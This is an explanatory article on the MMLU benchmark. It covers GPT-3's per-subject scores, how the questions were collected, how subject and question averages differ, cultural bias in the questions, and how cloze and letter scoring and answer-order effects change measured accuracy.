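# Measuring which subjects a language model answers well: the MMLU benchmark and its results for GPT-3

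## The question, the test and GPT-3

MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice test for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and yields a separate score for each. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced it in September of that year as a way to find a model's blind spots. Dan Hendrycks and three of his six co-authors worked at UC Berkeley, the others at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the University of Illinois. Hendrycks and colleagues presented the test at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021, and it became one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models so that they can compare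 the results.)

The MMLU benchmark measures which subjects a language model answers well and which it answers badly. A single overall score can't show this, so the results include the model's accuracy in each subject, which together form its profile. The best-known early profile is that of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

### Language models and pretraining

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce longer text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the step. The model processes an exam question like any other text, and the evaluator checks whether the model's most probable continuation is the correct answer.

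A neural network, a large set of simple connected units, produces the probabilities. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The result is a base model, which developers can refine further.

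GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, according to OpenAI's paper introducing the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI pretrained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of them came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from a second, more selective web collection, 16% from two sets of books, and 3% from English Wikipedia. Training covered the Wikipedia text more than three times, but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

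GPT-3's training data contains a great deal of law, medicine and chemistry, but nobody sorted it by subject or decided how much of each to include. The data's composition therefore gives only a vague idea of which subjects GPT-3 would be good at, so the model had to be tested.

### Testing a model without training it for the test

In 2020, developers usually got a language model to perform a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of that task and so changing its weights. Brown and colleagues wrote that this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and each new task needs a new set.

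Fine-tuning is close to unworkable for a test of many subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that fewer than 5,000 questions are available for the multistate bar exam, the test for American lawyers, and that nobody could plausibly learn the whole of the law from so few practice questions. Fine-tuning would also make the scores harder to interpret. If a model trains on law questions and then scores well on law, the score combines what it learned from general text with what it learned from those questions. Some of what it learned from the questions may be accidental regularities in how people wrote them, which is why Brown and colleagues warn that fine-tuned scores can exaggerate real ability.

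Few-shot prompting avoids the extra training. The evaluator writes a few solved examples into the prompt (the text that the model receives) and ends with an unsolved one. A translation prompt might list several English words, each with its French equivalent, and then one English word alone. The model continues the pattern, and its weights don't change. In zero-shot prompting, the evaluator supplies only an instruction or the question. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once, while MMLU uses at most five.

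Including examples in the prompt can raise GPT-3's score substantially. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat the fine-tuned systems of the day. On WebQuestions, another question-answering set, its score rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot.

Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns something new from the examples in the prompt or only recognises a kind of task that it met in pretraining. They suspect that the style of the WebQuestions items was unfamiliar to GPT-3, which would partly explain why examples raised its score so much there. This explanation is convenient for a test meant to measure what the model already knows. Five solved chemistry questions can hardly teach anyone chemistry, but they do show that the answer should be a single letter. Zero-shot prompts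 contain no examples, so a low score may mean only that the model continued the text in the wrong format.

Few-shot prompting also had drawbacks. On Natural Questions, a third dataset, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 36.6%. The method also worked best in large models. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the gain from added examples tended to grow with size. But by 2020 the method worked well enough to make a new kind of test possible. An evaluator could test the same unmodified model on law and then on chemistry by changing a few lines of text.

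### The tests that came before

The standard test at the time was *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of nine tasks in understanding English sentences. In one task, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In another, it judges whether a film review is favourable, and in several, whether one sentence follows from another. The GLUE website showed the score on each task but ranked systems by the plain average of the nine scores.

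That average climbed quickly. The best systems stood at 70.0 when GLUE came out and at 83.9 on May 24, 2019. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how people do on the same tasks and got 87.1. By early July the top system had 88.4, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, reported. (Hendrycks and colleagues say that models passed the human score within a year. On these dates it took slightly longer.)

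SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, but models soon came close to human performance on it too. By the end of 2019, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) had reported in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* that their model, T5, scored 88.9, compared with 89.8 for humans.

There is some reason to doubt the "human level" scores. Nangia and Bowman tested crowd workers with no special expertise, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are unreliable. For one SuperGLUE task, the human score comes from the majority vote of five workers on 100 test items. T5 also beat people by a wide margin on the reading-comprehension tasks, and Raffel and colleagues took this as a hint that the scoring might favour machine-made answers.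 So a model that scored above the human baseline did not necessarily understand English as well as a person does. Still, there was no headroom left, and a test is of little use for comparing the best systems when they all score near the top.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" also criticises older tests for leaving out specialised knowledge. Wang and colleagues chose SuperGLUE tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and excluded any that required specialised knowledge, such as those using medical notes or scientific papers. One sample item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. An MMLU question, by contrast, describes a thyroid operation in which a surgeon ties off several blood vessels in the patient's neck. The patient's blood calcium is low afterwards,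 and the model must pick the vessel whose damage explains it.

SuperGLUE's rule made sense for a test of language understanding. But by then models were being trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and Hendrycks and colleagues observed that existing benchmarks tested hardly any of the specialised material in those texts. They built MMLU to test models on that material, using questions about subjects that people have to study, taken from freely available sources such as practice exams.

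### One average, two profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues could have tested the same broad range of subjects without scoring each one, by pooling all the questions and publishing one number. An invented example with two models and four subjects shows what information would have been lost.

| Subject | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 80% | 30% |
| History | 70% | 40% |
| Physics | 40% | 70% |
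| Chemistry | 30% | 80% |
| **Average** | **55%** | **55%** |

The two models have the same average score but opposite strengths and weaknesses, so the average in the bottom row wouldn't help a law office choose between them.

Model A's 30% in chemistry is also worse than it looks, because every MMLU question has four options and blind guessing gets 25% right on average. Scores should be compared with this chance level rather than with zero. Suppose a model has the right answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. For 30% accuracy, *k* is about 7%; for 80%, it is about 73%. The formula is crude, because a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time without having the answer, but it shows that a score just above 25% is little better than guessing.

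The two models tie only because of the test's mix of questions. If the test had three times as many law questions as questions in any other subject, and every question counted equally, Model A would average 63% and Model B 47%, with no change in either model. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that averages depend on which items a test contains, and that a simple average across tasks treats them all as equally important, usually without any argument that they are.

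Real models behave like the invented ones, though less neatly. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared three of that year's leading models on 12 benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 questions and name the skill used in each step, then computed each model's accuracy on each skill. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4% of one another in overall accuracy, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. When the researchers sent each question to the model strongest in the relevant skills, overall accuracy rose by about 3%.

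Newer models show the same pattern within a single subject. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), which tests areas within machine learning, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally good at questions on recommender systems, but there is a large gap between them on online and sequential learning.

Breaking an average score down by subject is useful, but it doesn't show how consistently a model answers a question when the wording changes. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models MMLU questions in several equivalent wordings. Two versions of Meta's Llama model had average scores within 0.1 points of each other. The older version led by 10.0 points when a question counted only if the model answered all five wordings correctly, but trailed by 9.3 points when one correct answer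 was enough.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users cannot tell where it is reliable. Safety evaluators share this concern, but they also worry that a model may be good at something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An evaluator concerned about this risk needs to see the biology and chemistry scores, since a high history score is irrelevant to it.

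Burnell and colleagues show how an average can hide a weakness with the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They recommend publishing breakdowns alongside averages, but caution that smaller slices of data make it easier to mistake a chance result for a real one.

In 2020 GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, well above chance. Its subject scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Later models have scored far higher. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as matching or exceeding experts on standardised tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects, including undergraduate chemistry.

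## Choosing the subjects and collecting the questions

To profile a model, an evaluator must first decide what counts as a subject and where to get the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues give no theory for their choice of 57 subjects, and note only that 57 is also the number of Atari games in a test for game-playing programs.

### Fifty-seven subjects in four groups

| Subject group | Subjects | Examples |
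|---|---|---|
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 19 | Abstract Algebra, College Chemistry, Computer Security |
| Humanities | 13 | Professional Law, Philosophy, High School US History |
| Social sciences | 12 | Econometrics, Sociology, US Foreign Policy |
| Other | 13 | Professional Medicine, Marketing, Global Facts |

The "other" group holds subjects that fit nowhere else, along with some for which Hendrycks and colleagues could not find thousands of free questions. It includes most of the medical subjects, although Anatomy is in STEM. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) later split the group into seven medical subjects, four business subjects and two others. The group's score averages results on a medical licensing exam, marketing and pop-culture trivia, so it is hard to say what ability it measures.

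The subjects range in difficulty from elementary to professional, and 25 of the 57 subject names include a level: one Elementary, 14 High School, six College and four Professional. The other 32, such as Nutrition and Machine Learning, do not. Mathematics covers the most levels, with Elementary, High School and College versions, but no topic has all four.

### Existing exams instead of new questions

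Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or were written for readers of Oxford University Press books. High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for the psychologists' licensing exam.

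Writing nearly 16,000 new questions would have required specialists in dozens of fields. Existing exam questions come with answers and a rough level of difficulty, and some exams have published results showing how well people do.

The drawback is that the supply of free questions partly determines what the test covers. MMLU has 15 times as many questions on American legal practice as on college chemistry, a ratio that a syllabus committee would probably not have chosen for a test of human knowledge. Researchers call choosing material because it is easy to get convenience sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether they measure what they claim to. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 27% of the benchmarks in that review relied at least partly on convenience sampling.

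Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) presents evidence that this has happened with MMLU. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the collected questions contain errors.

### Multiple choice instead of free answers

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is difficult to grade and had no standard metric. A program can grade a four-option question by comparing the model's choice with the answer key.

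One of the paper's College Biology examples shows how multiple-choice options make guessing easier. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele (a gene variant that has an effect only when a person inherits two copies), and the question asks what proportion of people carry a single copy. If the allele's frequency is *q*, then *q*² = 1/400, so *q* = 1/20, and the proportion of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. Without them, a student would have to work out the answer, but a test-taker who sees them can discard 1/400, which only repeats the number in the question, and then has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly without knowing any genetics. Well-chosen wrong options partly make up for this, since 19/400 catches anyone who forgets the factor of 2.

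The loss is larger in law, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe legal understanding as including the ability to give answers with stipulations and explanations. In one of their examples, a salesman ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is injured by an explosive that the householder buried in the driveway. The options combine a verdict with a reason, such as "No, because Seller ignored the sign", so the model only has to recognise a sound legal reason instead of writing one.

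The test is also text-only, because GPT-3 and similar models of the time could not process images. Mathematical expressions appear as typed symbols or in LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas.

### Subjects instead of skills

The questions could also have been sorted by skill, as later work by Moayeri and colleagues shows. Sorting by subject takes less work, because an exam already has its subject in its title, and it suits users who think in subjects, like the law office choosing between two models.

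However, MMLU does not separately score skills that many subjects require. Elementary Mathematics, College Physics, Econometrics and Professional Accounting all include calculations, so a model that is bad at arithmetic will lose points in all four. Someone reading its scores will see four weak subjects, though poor arithmetic may explain all of them.

### Example, validation and test questions

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three sets. The development set has five questions per subject (285 in total), used as solved examples in few-shot prompts. Because these questions are fixed, every model can get the same examples. The validation set has 1,540 questions, which evaluators can use to try out different settings without touching the test set. The test set has 14,079 questions and is used for the published scores.

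These figures add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for evaluation software, lists 14,042 questions in the released test file, 37 fewer than the paper reports. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page lists 13,937 distinct question texts among them, so about a hundred questions repeat the wording of another. These differences have little effect on the average, since 37 questions are under 0.3% of the test.

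Every subject has at least 100 test questions, which is more than most exams for people have, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. Ten subjects have exactly 100, including US Foreign Policy, GPT-3's best subject, and College Chemistry, its worst. A single question in either subject therefore changes the score by one percentage point.

The validation sets are much smaller. TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a catalogue page for the released files, lists 170 validation questions for Professional Law but only eight for College Chemistry. Eight questions are too few to tell which prompt works best for chemistry, so in practice an evaluator has to choose settings for the whole test.

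### What a subject's name covers

A model's score in an MMLU subject depends on how hard the questions are and what form they take, as well as on the topic. For example, MMLU has three law subjects, and *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a Meta language model, lists GPT-3's scores as 55.5% in International Law, 55.0% in Jurisprudence and 34.5% in Professional Law.

The 20-point gap could have several causes. The topics differ, since Jurisprudence covers legal philosophy and Professional Law covers matters such as contracts, evidence and crimes. The level differs too, because Professional Law resembles the exam that American lawyers must pass. The Professional Law questions are also longer. One Jurisprudence example is a single-line question about which position the philosopher John Rawls thought people would be least likely to adopt. In a Professional Law example, a man angry about a noisy party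 fires a gun through his neighbour's window, meaning only to damage the house, and the bullet ricochets and kills a guest. The model has to pick the crime he will most likely be found guilty of. EvalScope's prompts, which contain five solved examples and the question, average 1,851 characters for Jurisprudence and 8,077 for Professional Law.

The subject scores alone can't separate these causes, because MMLU has no easy version of Professional Law and no long-form version of Jurisprudence. Comparisons between fields have the same problem. GPT-3 scored between 53% and 56% on the three history subjects, but all three are at high-school level, so anyone who concludes that it was better at history than at law is partly comparing a school exam with a professional one.

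Question formats vary widely, even among subjects that sound alike. Prompts for World Religions average 1,052 characters, while those for High School European History average 13,421 because the questions include long quotations from historical documents. Each Moral Scenarios question requires judging two separate situations at once, an unusual format that may affect the score.

Sometimes even the topic isn't what the subject's name suggests. The sample question for Virology describes a study of 130 diabetic patients, some with high levels of a blood protein, and asks for the formula for their relative risk of heart trouble, but it doesn't involve a virus. College Medicine covers some sociology as well as biochemistry. Reading 20 or so of a subject's questions is probably a better first step in interpreting a surprising score than thinking about the subject's name.

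### Two human reference points

For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues recruited people without special expertise through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These workers got 34.5% of the questions right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would get about 89.8%. The earlier correction for blind guessing lowers these scores to about 13% for the workers and about 86% for the experts, and it lowers GPT-3's 43.9% to about 25%.

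The crowd workers' score shows that most of MMLU is beyond everyday knowledge, but Hendrycks and colleagues report neither how many workers took part nor how they scored in each subject. Without scores by subject, readers cannot tell whether GPT-3's 26% in College Chemistry was worse than a layperson's result, or whether laypeople also find those questions nearly impossible to answer.

A bigger problem with the expert score is that no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used 95th-percentile scores from real exams, meaning scores better than those of 95% of the people taking each exam. For the medical licensing exam, this is around 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an educated guess. They then combined the results into one number.

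So 89.8% describes an imaginary panel with a top candidate for every subject. An ordinary practising doctor or lawyer would probably score lower in their own field, and much lower across all 57. The figure is based partly on guesses, so it is less precise than its decimal place suggests. A model that reaches 90% has matched this estimate, which is weaker evidence of expert ability than beating real specialists on the same questions. Errors in the answer key also mean that a specialist who answers correctly will sometimes be marked wrong.

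### Averaging over questions or over subjects

The number of test questions varies greatly by subject. EvalScope and TensorFlow's catalogue both list 1,534 for Professional Law and 895 for Moral Scenarios. Together, these two subjects make up 52% of the 4,705 test questions in the humanities. The other 11 humanities subjects share the remaining 2,276.

There are two ways to combine subject scores. If subject *i* has *n*ᵢ questions and the model's accuracy on it is *a*ᵢ, the average over questions is

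Σ *n*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ,

while the average over *S* subjects is

(1/*S*) Σ *a*ᵢ.

Hendrycks and colleagues published weighted averages, in which a subject with more questions counts for more. GPT-3's weighted average in the humanities was 40.8%, or about 1,920 correct answers. It scored 34.5% in Professional Law (about 529 correct) and 26.0% in Moral Scenarios (about 233 correct), for a combined 31% on these two large subjects. The remaining 1,158 or so correct answers came from the other 11 subjects, where its accuracy was therefore about 51%.

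The published 40.8% thus combines a score not far above chance on two subjects with a much better one on the other 11. It also depends heavily on Professional Law, where a 10-point improvement would raise the humanities score by 3.3 points. The same improvement in Jurisprudence, which has 108 questions, would raise it by 0.2.

The table compares the two methods for all four groups. The averages over subjects are approximate because the subject scores in *LLaMA* appear to be rounded to the nearest half-point and differ slightly from the original scores.

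| Subject group | Test questions | GPT-3, average over questions | GPT-3, average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 4,705 | 40.8% | about 47% |
| Social sciences | 3,077 | 50.4% | about 51% |
| STEM | 3,153 | 36.7% | about 38% |
| Other | 3,107 | 48.8% | about 47% |
| **All** | **14,042** | **43.9%** | **about 45%** |

Averaging over subjects instead of questions hardly changes GPT-3's overall score, but it raises the humanities score by about six points. The humanities are then level with "other" and well ahead of STEM, whereas averaging over questions makes them look like a weak area, closer to STEM than to the social sciences.

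Both averaging methods have drawbacks. An average over questions gives Professional Law 11% of the weight, most likely because practice questions for the bar exam were easy to find. An average over subjects weights every subject equally, so it depends on how the subjects were divided. History counts three times because the students collected European, US and world history separately. This method also gives a 100-question subject as much influence as a 1,534-question one, even though the smaller subject's score is less certain. Published group scores are comparable only if they use the same method. For the humanities, it is better to look at Professional Law and Moral Scenarios separately from the rest.

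### Questions that depend on Western or US knowledge

Because the students mostly used American exams, many questions are about the United States even when the subject's name doesn't mention it. The example question for High School Government and Politics is about James Madison's *Federalist* No. 10, the one for Professional Accounting is about a US federal income tax penalty, and the one for High School Macroeconomics is about US gross domestic product.

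Singh and colleagues measured how common this is. They drew 50 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in total. Two hundred professional and volunteer annotators marked whether answering each question correctly depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. Singh and colleagues call a question culturally sensitive if it has any of the three labels.

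They found 792 such questions, or 28% of the sample. Among the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture and 4% for South Asian culture, the next most common. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States and 8% knowledge of the United Kingdom. Among the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe.

The share of culturally sensitive questions varies widely by subject. It was 68% of the sampled questions in the humanities, 35% in the social sciences and 2% in STEM. Every sampled question in World Religions and Moral Scenarios had at least one label. Annotators disagreed most on Moral Scenarios, though its instructions state that judgements should follow US moral standards.

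The 28% gives every subject equal weight, since each contributed 50 questions. The real test has a much larger proportion of humanities questions than this sample. Weighting each group's rate by its actual number of questions raises the share to roughly 35%. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that large and small subjects within a group have similar rates.

The label is broad, and a high rate is not always a flaw. A US history exam has to ask about the US, and a question about a European philosopher may count as Western without being biased. The problem is greater for subjects with general names. Professional Law, for example, tests American law, so a French law firm could be misled by a model's score on it.

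Singh and colleagues also checked whether cultural dependence affects comparisons between models. They translated MMLU into 41 languages, tested 14 models, and compared each model's rank on the whole annotated sample with its rank on the culturally sensitive questions and its rank on the remaining questions. On average, 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places, while 3.4 models changed rank on the remaining questions, by a total of 3.7 places.

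Culture may explain only part of that difference. The unlabeled questions make up 72% of the sample used for the original ranking, so a ranking based on them was bound to be similar. There are fewer sensitive questions, which makes ranks based on them less stable, and 56% of them are from the humanities, compared with 10% of the rest. A model that is good at the humanities would therefore rise on the sensitive questions even if it had no particular grasp of Western culture.

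A Chinese test built the same way shows how much the choice of exams affects scores. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, 2023) contains 11,900 questions on medicine, law, psychology and education, collected from Chinese exams. The law questions come from China's national qualification exam for legal professionals and cover topics such as Chinese legal history and the country's socialist theory of the rule of law. GPT-3.5-turbo, a successor to GPT-3, did best of the seven models tested. Without solved examples, it scored 51.2% in medicine but only 23.9% in law.

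Zeng describes the law scores as close to random, but this is hard to judge because some of the questions have more than one correct option. If a test-taker must find the exact combination among four options, there are 15 possible answers, and blind guessing succeeds about 7% of the time instead of 25%. The chance level therefore depends on how many of the law questions are of this kind, and a score of 23.9% may be well above it.

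## Putting the questions to the model and scoring the answers

An evaluator has to turn each question into text that a language model can continue, and then score the continuation. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a method that suited GPT-3, which had no special training in following instructions. Other evaluators have since changed nearly every step, and some of these changes move a model's score by more than 10 points.

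### The original procedure

Hendrycks and colleagues put four things in each prompt, in this order:

1. An opening line, "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", which ends with the subject's name.
2. Up to five solved examples from the subject's development set, each with its options and the correct letter.
3. The test question, with its options labelled A to D.
4. The word "Answer:".

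For each question, GPT-3 assigned a probability to every possible next token. The evaluators took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's answer. A subject's score is the share of its test questions that the model answered correctly.

Each prompt includes up to five examples, but in subjects where questions are long, GPT-3 probably got fewer than five for many of them. Its limit of 2,048 tokens is roughly 8,200 characters, at the usual estimate of four characters per token. A five-example prompt for Professional Law is about that long on average, and one for High School European History is much longer. Even so, GPT-3's scores carry the same "few-shot" label in every subject.

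One of the paper's mathematics examples is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, …, 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is B, 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100. The table gives invented probabilities for the token after "Answer:".

| Next token | With five solved examples | With none |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.03 |
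| D | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 76 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| All others | 0.06 | 0.15 |

B is the most probable letter in both columns, so the model's answer is marked correct both times. The size of B's lead and the probabilities of tokens other than the four letters don't affect the score, though evaluators also use the letter probabilities to compute the model's confidence. In the right-hand column, the most probable token is "76", which is the correct answer but not a letter. A model generating text freely would most likely have produced that instead of a letter. Solved examples make this less likely, and they also raised GPT-3's average from about 37.7% to 43.9%.

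### Scoring the letter or the text

Most evaluators at the time used a different method, called cloze scoring. They showed the model the question without its options, measured how probable each option's text was as a continuation, and counted the most probable one as the model's answer.

The raw probabilities are hard to compare, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and so shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.05, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The second option fits better at every step, but its total is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, so it loses. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the *n*th root for an option of *n* tokens:

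(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The two options then score 0.05 and 0.4, and the longer one wins.

Common words also have an unfair advantage. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, use a question about which plants do well in greenhouses, with pizza, lollipops and French beans among the options. "Pizza" is a likely word in many contexts. A second correction, unconditional normalisation, divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:":

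P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

If "pizza" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.002 without it, its ratio is 2. If "French beans" has a probability of only 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 without it, its ratio is 100, so it is the chosen answer.

The choice of correction can greatly affect a model's score. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 scored 35.0% with raw probabilities, 46.8% with length normalisation and 57.4% with unconditional normalisation. On two other datasets length normalisation did best, so no single correction is best for every dataset.

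Even with a correction, cloze scoring partly rewards text that reads naturally. Robinson and colleagues showed this with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on computer code. When they randomly changed the capitalisation of the options, cloze accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points on three datasets, while letter accuracy fell by 1.3. Cloze scoring also prevents the model from comparing the options, and some MMLU questions make little sense without them. For instance, one of the solved examples for Anatomy has "None of the above" as an option.

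Letter scoring avoids these problems and takes only one run of the model per question, while cloze scoring takes four runs for four options, or eight with unconditional normalisation. The cloze test of Codex on MMLU took Robinson and colleagues more than a week, partly because OpenAI limited how many requests they could send. But letter scoring requires the model to connect the content of an option with its letter, an ability that has nothing to do with the subject.

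### Symbol binding

Robinson and colleagues call this ability symbol binding, and they found that GPT-3 was not very good at it. On the greenhouse question, GPT-3 gave the letter A the highest probability both when A stood for pizza and after they reversed the options so that A stood for French beans.

To test symbol binding, the model answers each question with its options in every possible order, which for four options means 4! = 24 times. Each letter it gives is matched to the text of the option it stood for. The score for a question is the share of the orders in which the model chose its most frequent text, and the average over all questions is the model's proportion of plurality agreement. A model that chooses the same text in every order gets 100%, even if the text is wrong, while one that always answers "A" gets 25%, because each option comes first in six of the 24 orders.

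On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the consistency of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was close to the 25% minimum. GPT-3 did better, especially with solved examples in the prompt, but Codex was roughly twice as consistent. The next table shows how accurate GPT-3 and Codex were with each scoring method, using five solved examples. In StoryCloze, the model picks the better of two endings to a short story, and RACE-m is a reading test from Chinese middle schools.

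| Dataset | GPT-3, best cloze method | GPT-3, letters | Codex, best cloze method | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4% | 41.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |
| StoryCloze | 76.4% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 97.4% |
| RACE-m | 57.2% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 89.2% |

GPT-3 did better with cloze scoring on all three datasets, and Codex did better with letters. On OpenBookQA, Codex beat GPT-3 by 8 points with cloze scoring and by 42 points with letters. Robinson and colleagues say Codex's extra training data consisted only of Python files, which can hardly have contained much elementary science, so most of the 42 points probably come from better symbol binding.

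The comparison slightly favours cloze scoring, because it uses whichever of the three versions did best on the test questions. But GPT-3's length-normalised score on OpenBookQA, 46.8%, is also higher than its letter score.

Because Hendrycks and colleagues used letter scoring, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU probably understates how many of the answers it had learned. Adding 16 points wouldn't be a sound correction, because Robinson and colleagues didn't test GPT-3 on MMLU, and MMLU questions are harder than OpenBookQA's and more often depend on the answer options. They did test Codex on MMLU, where it scored 49.5% with the best cloze method and 62.1% with letters, both zero-shot.

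Weak symbol binding can't fully explain GPT-3's pattern of scores across subjects either, because the same procedure gave it 69% in US Foreign Policy. It may still have lowered some subject scores more than others. If a model defaults to a particular letter when it only weakly favours one option, its scores will fall most in the subjects it has learned least about.

Codex scored 13.6% zero-shot in Moral Disputes, far below chance, and 75.1% after one solved example. A single example is very unlikely to have taught it ethics, so the low score is an extreme case of a format problem.

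### How models arrive at a letter

An evaluator can test symbol binding separately with questions that require no outside knowledge. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, wrote questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and listed four colours as options. All the models they tested got every question right when they could write the colour. Some models made mistakes when they had to give a letter instead, and those mistakes must have come from the format. Many others were nearly perfect with letters but scored far lower on MMLU, so symbol binding wasn't their main problem there. The test has only 105 questions, so it would be a quick check before interpreting a low MMLU score.

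Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for where in the network the answer letter is determined. They ran the same question twice, with the correct option at A and then at B, and copied the internal state of one layer (a stage of the network's processing) from the second run into the first. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state of layer 24 was enough to change the answer from A to B.

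Models seem to select an option before they select its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to predict a model's answer from its internal activity, then reassigned the letters without moving the option texts. Right after the last option, the classifiers could still identify the position of the chosen text, but they could identify its letter only close to the point where the model answers. So a model could in principle select the right option and then give the wrong letter. Wong and colleagues studied two fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and neither they nor Wiegreffe and colleagues examined GPT-3.

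### The order of the options

Some newer models have a letter preference as strong as GPT-3's on the greenhouse question. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, answered "A" 81% of the time. It was accurate when the correct answer was A, but did worse than chance when the correct answer was B, C or D. Google's Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate whichever letter was correct.

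To remove the effect of such preferences on guesses, Ali asked each question four times, moving the options along one place each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right all four times. If a guessing model picks the letters with fixed probabilities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, its chance of getting credit for a question is *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*. This is at most (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, compared with 1 in 4 on the ordinary test. However, this method requires four times as many queries, and its scores are not comparable with ordinary MMLU scores.

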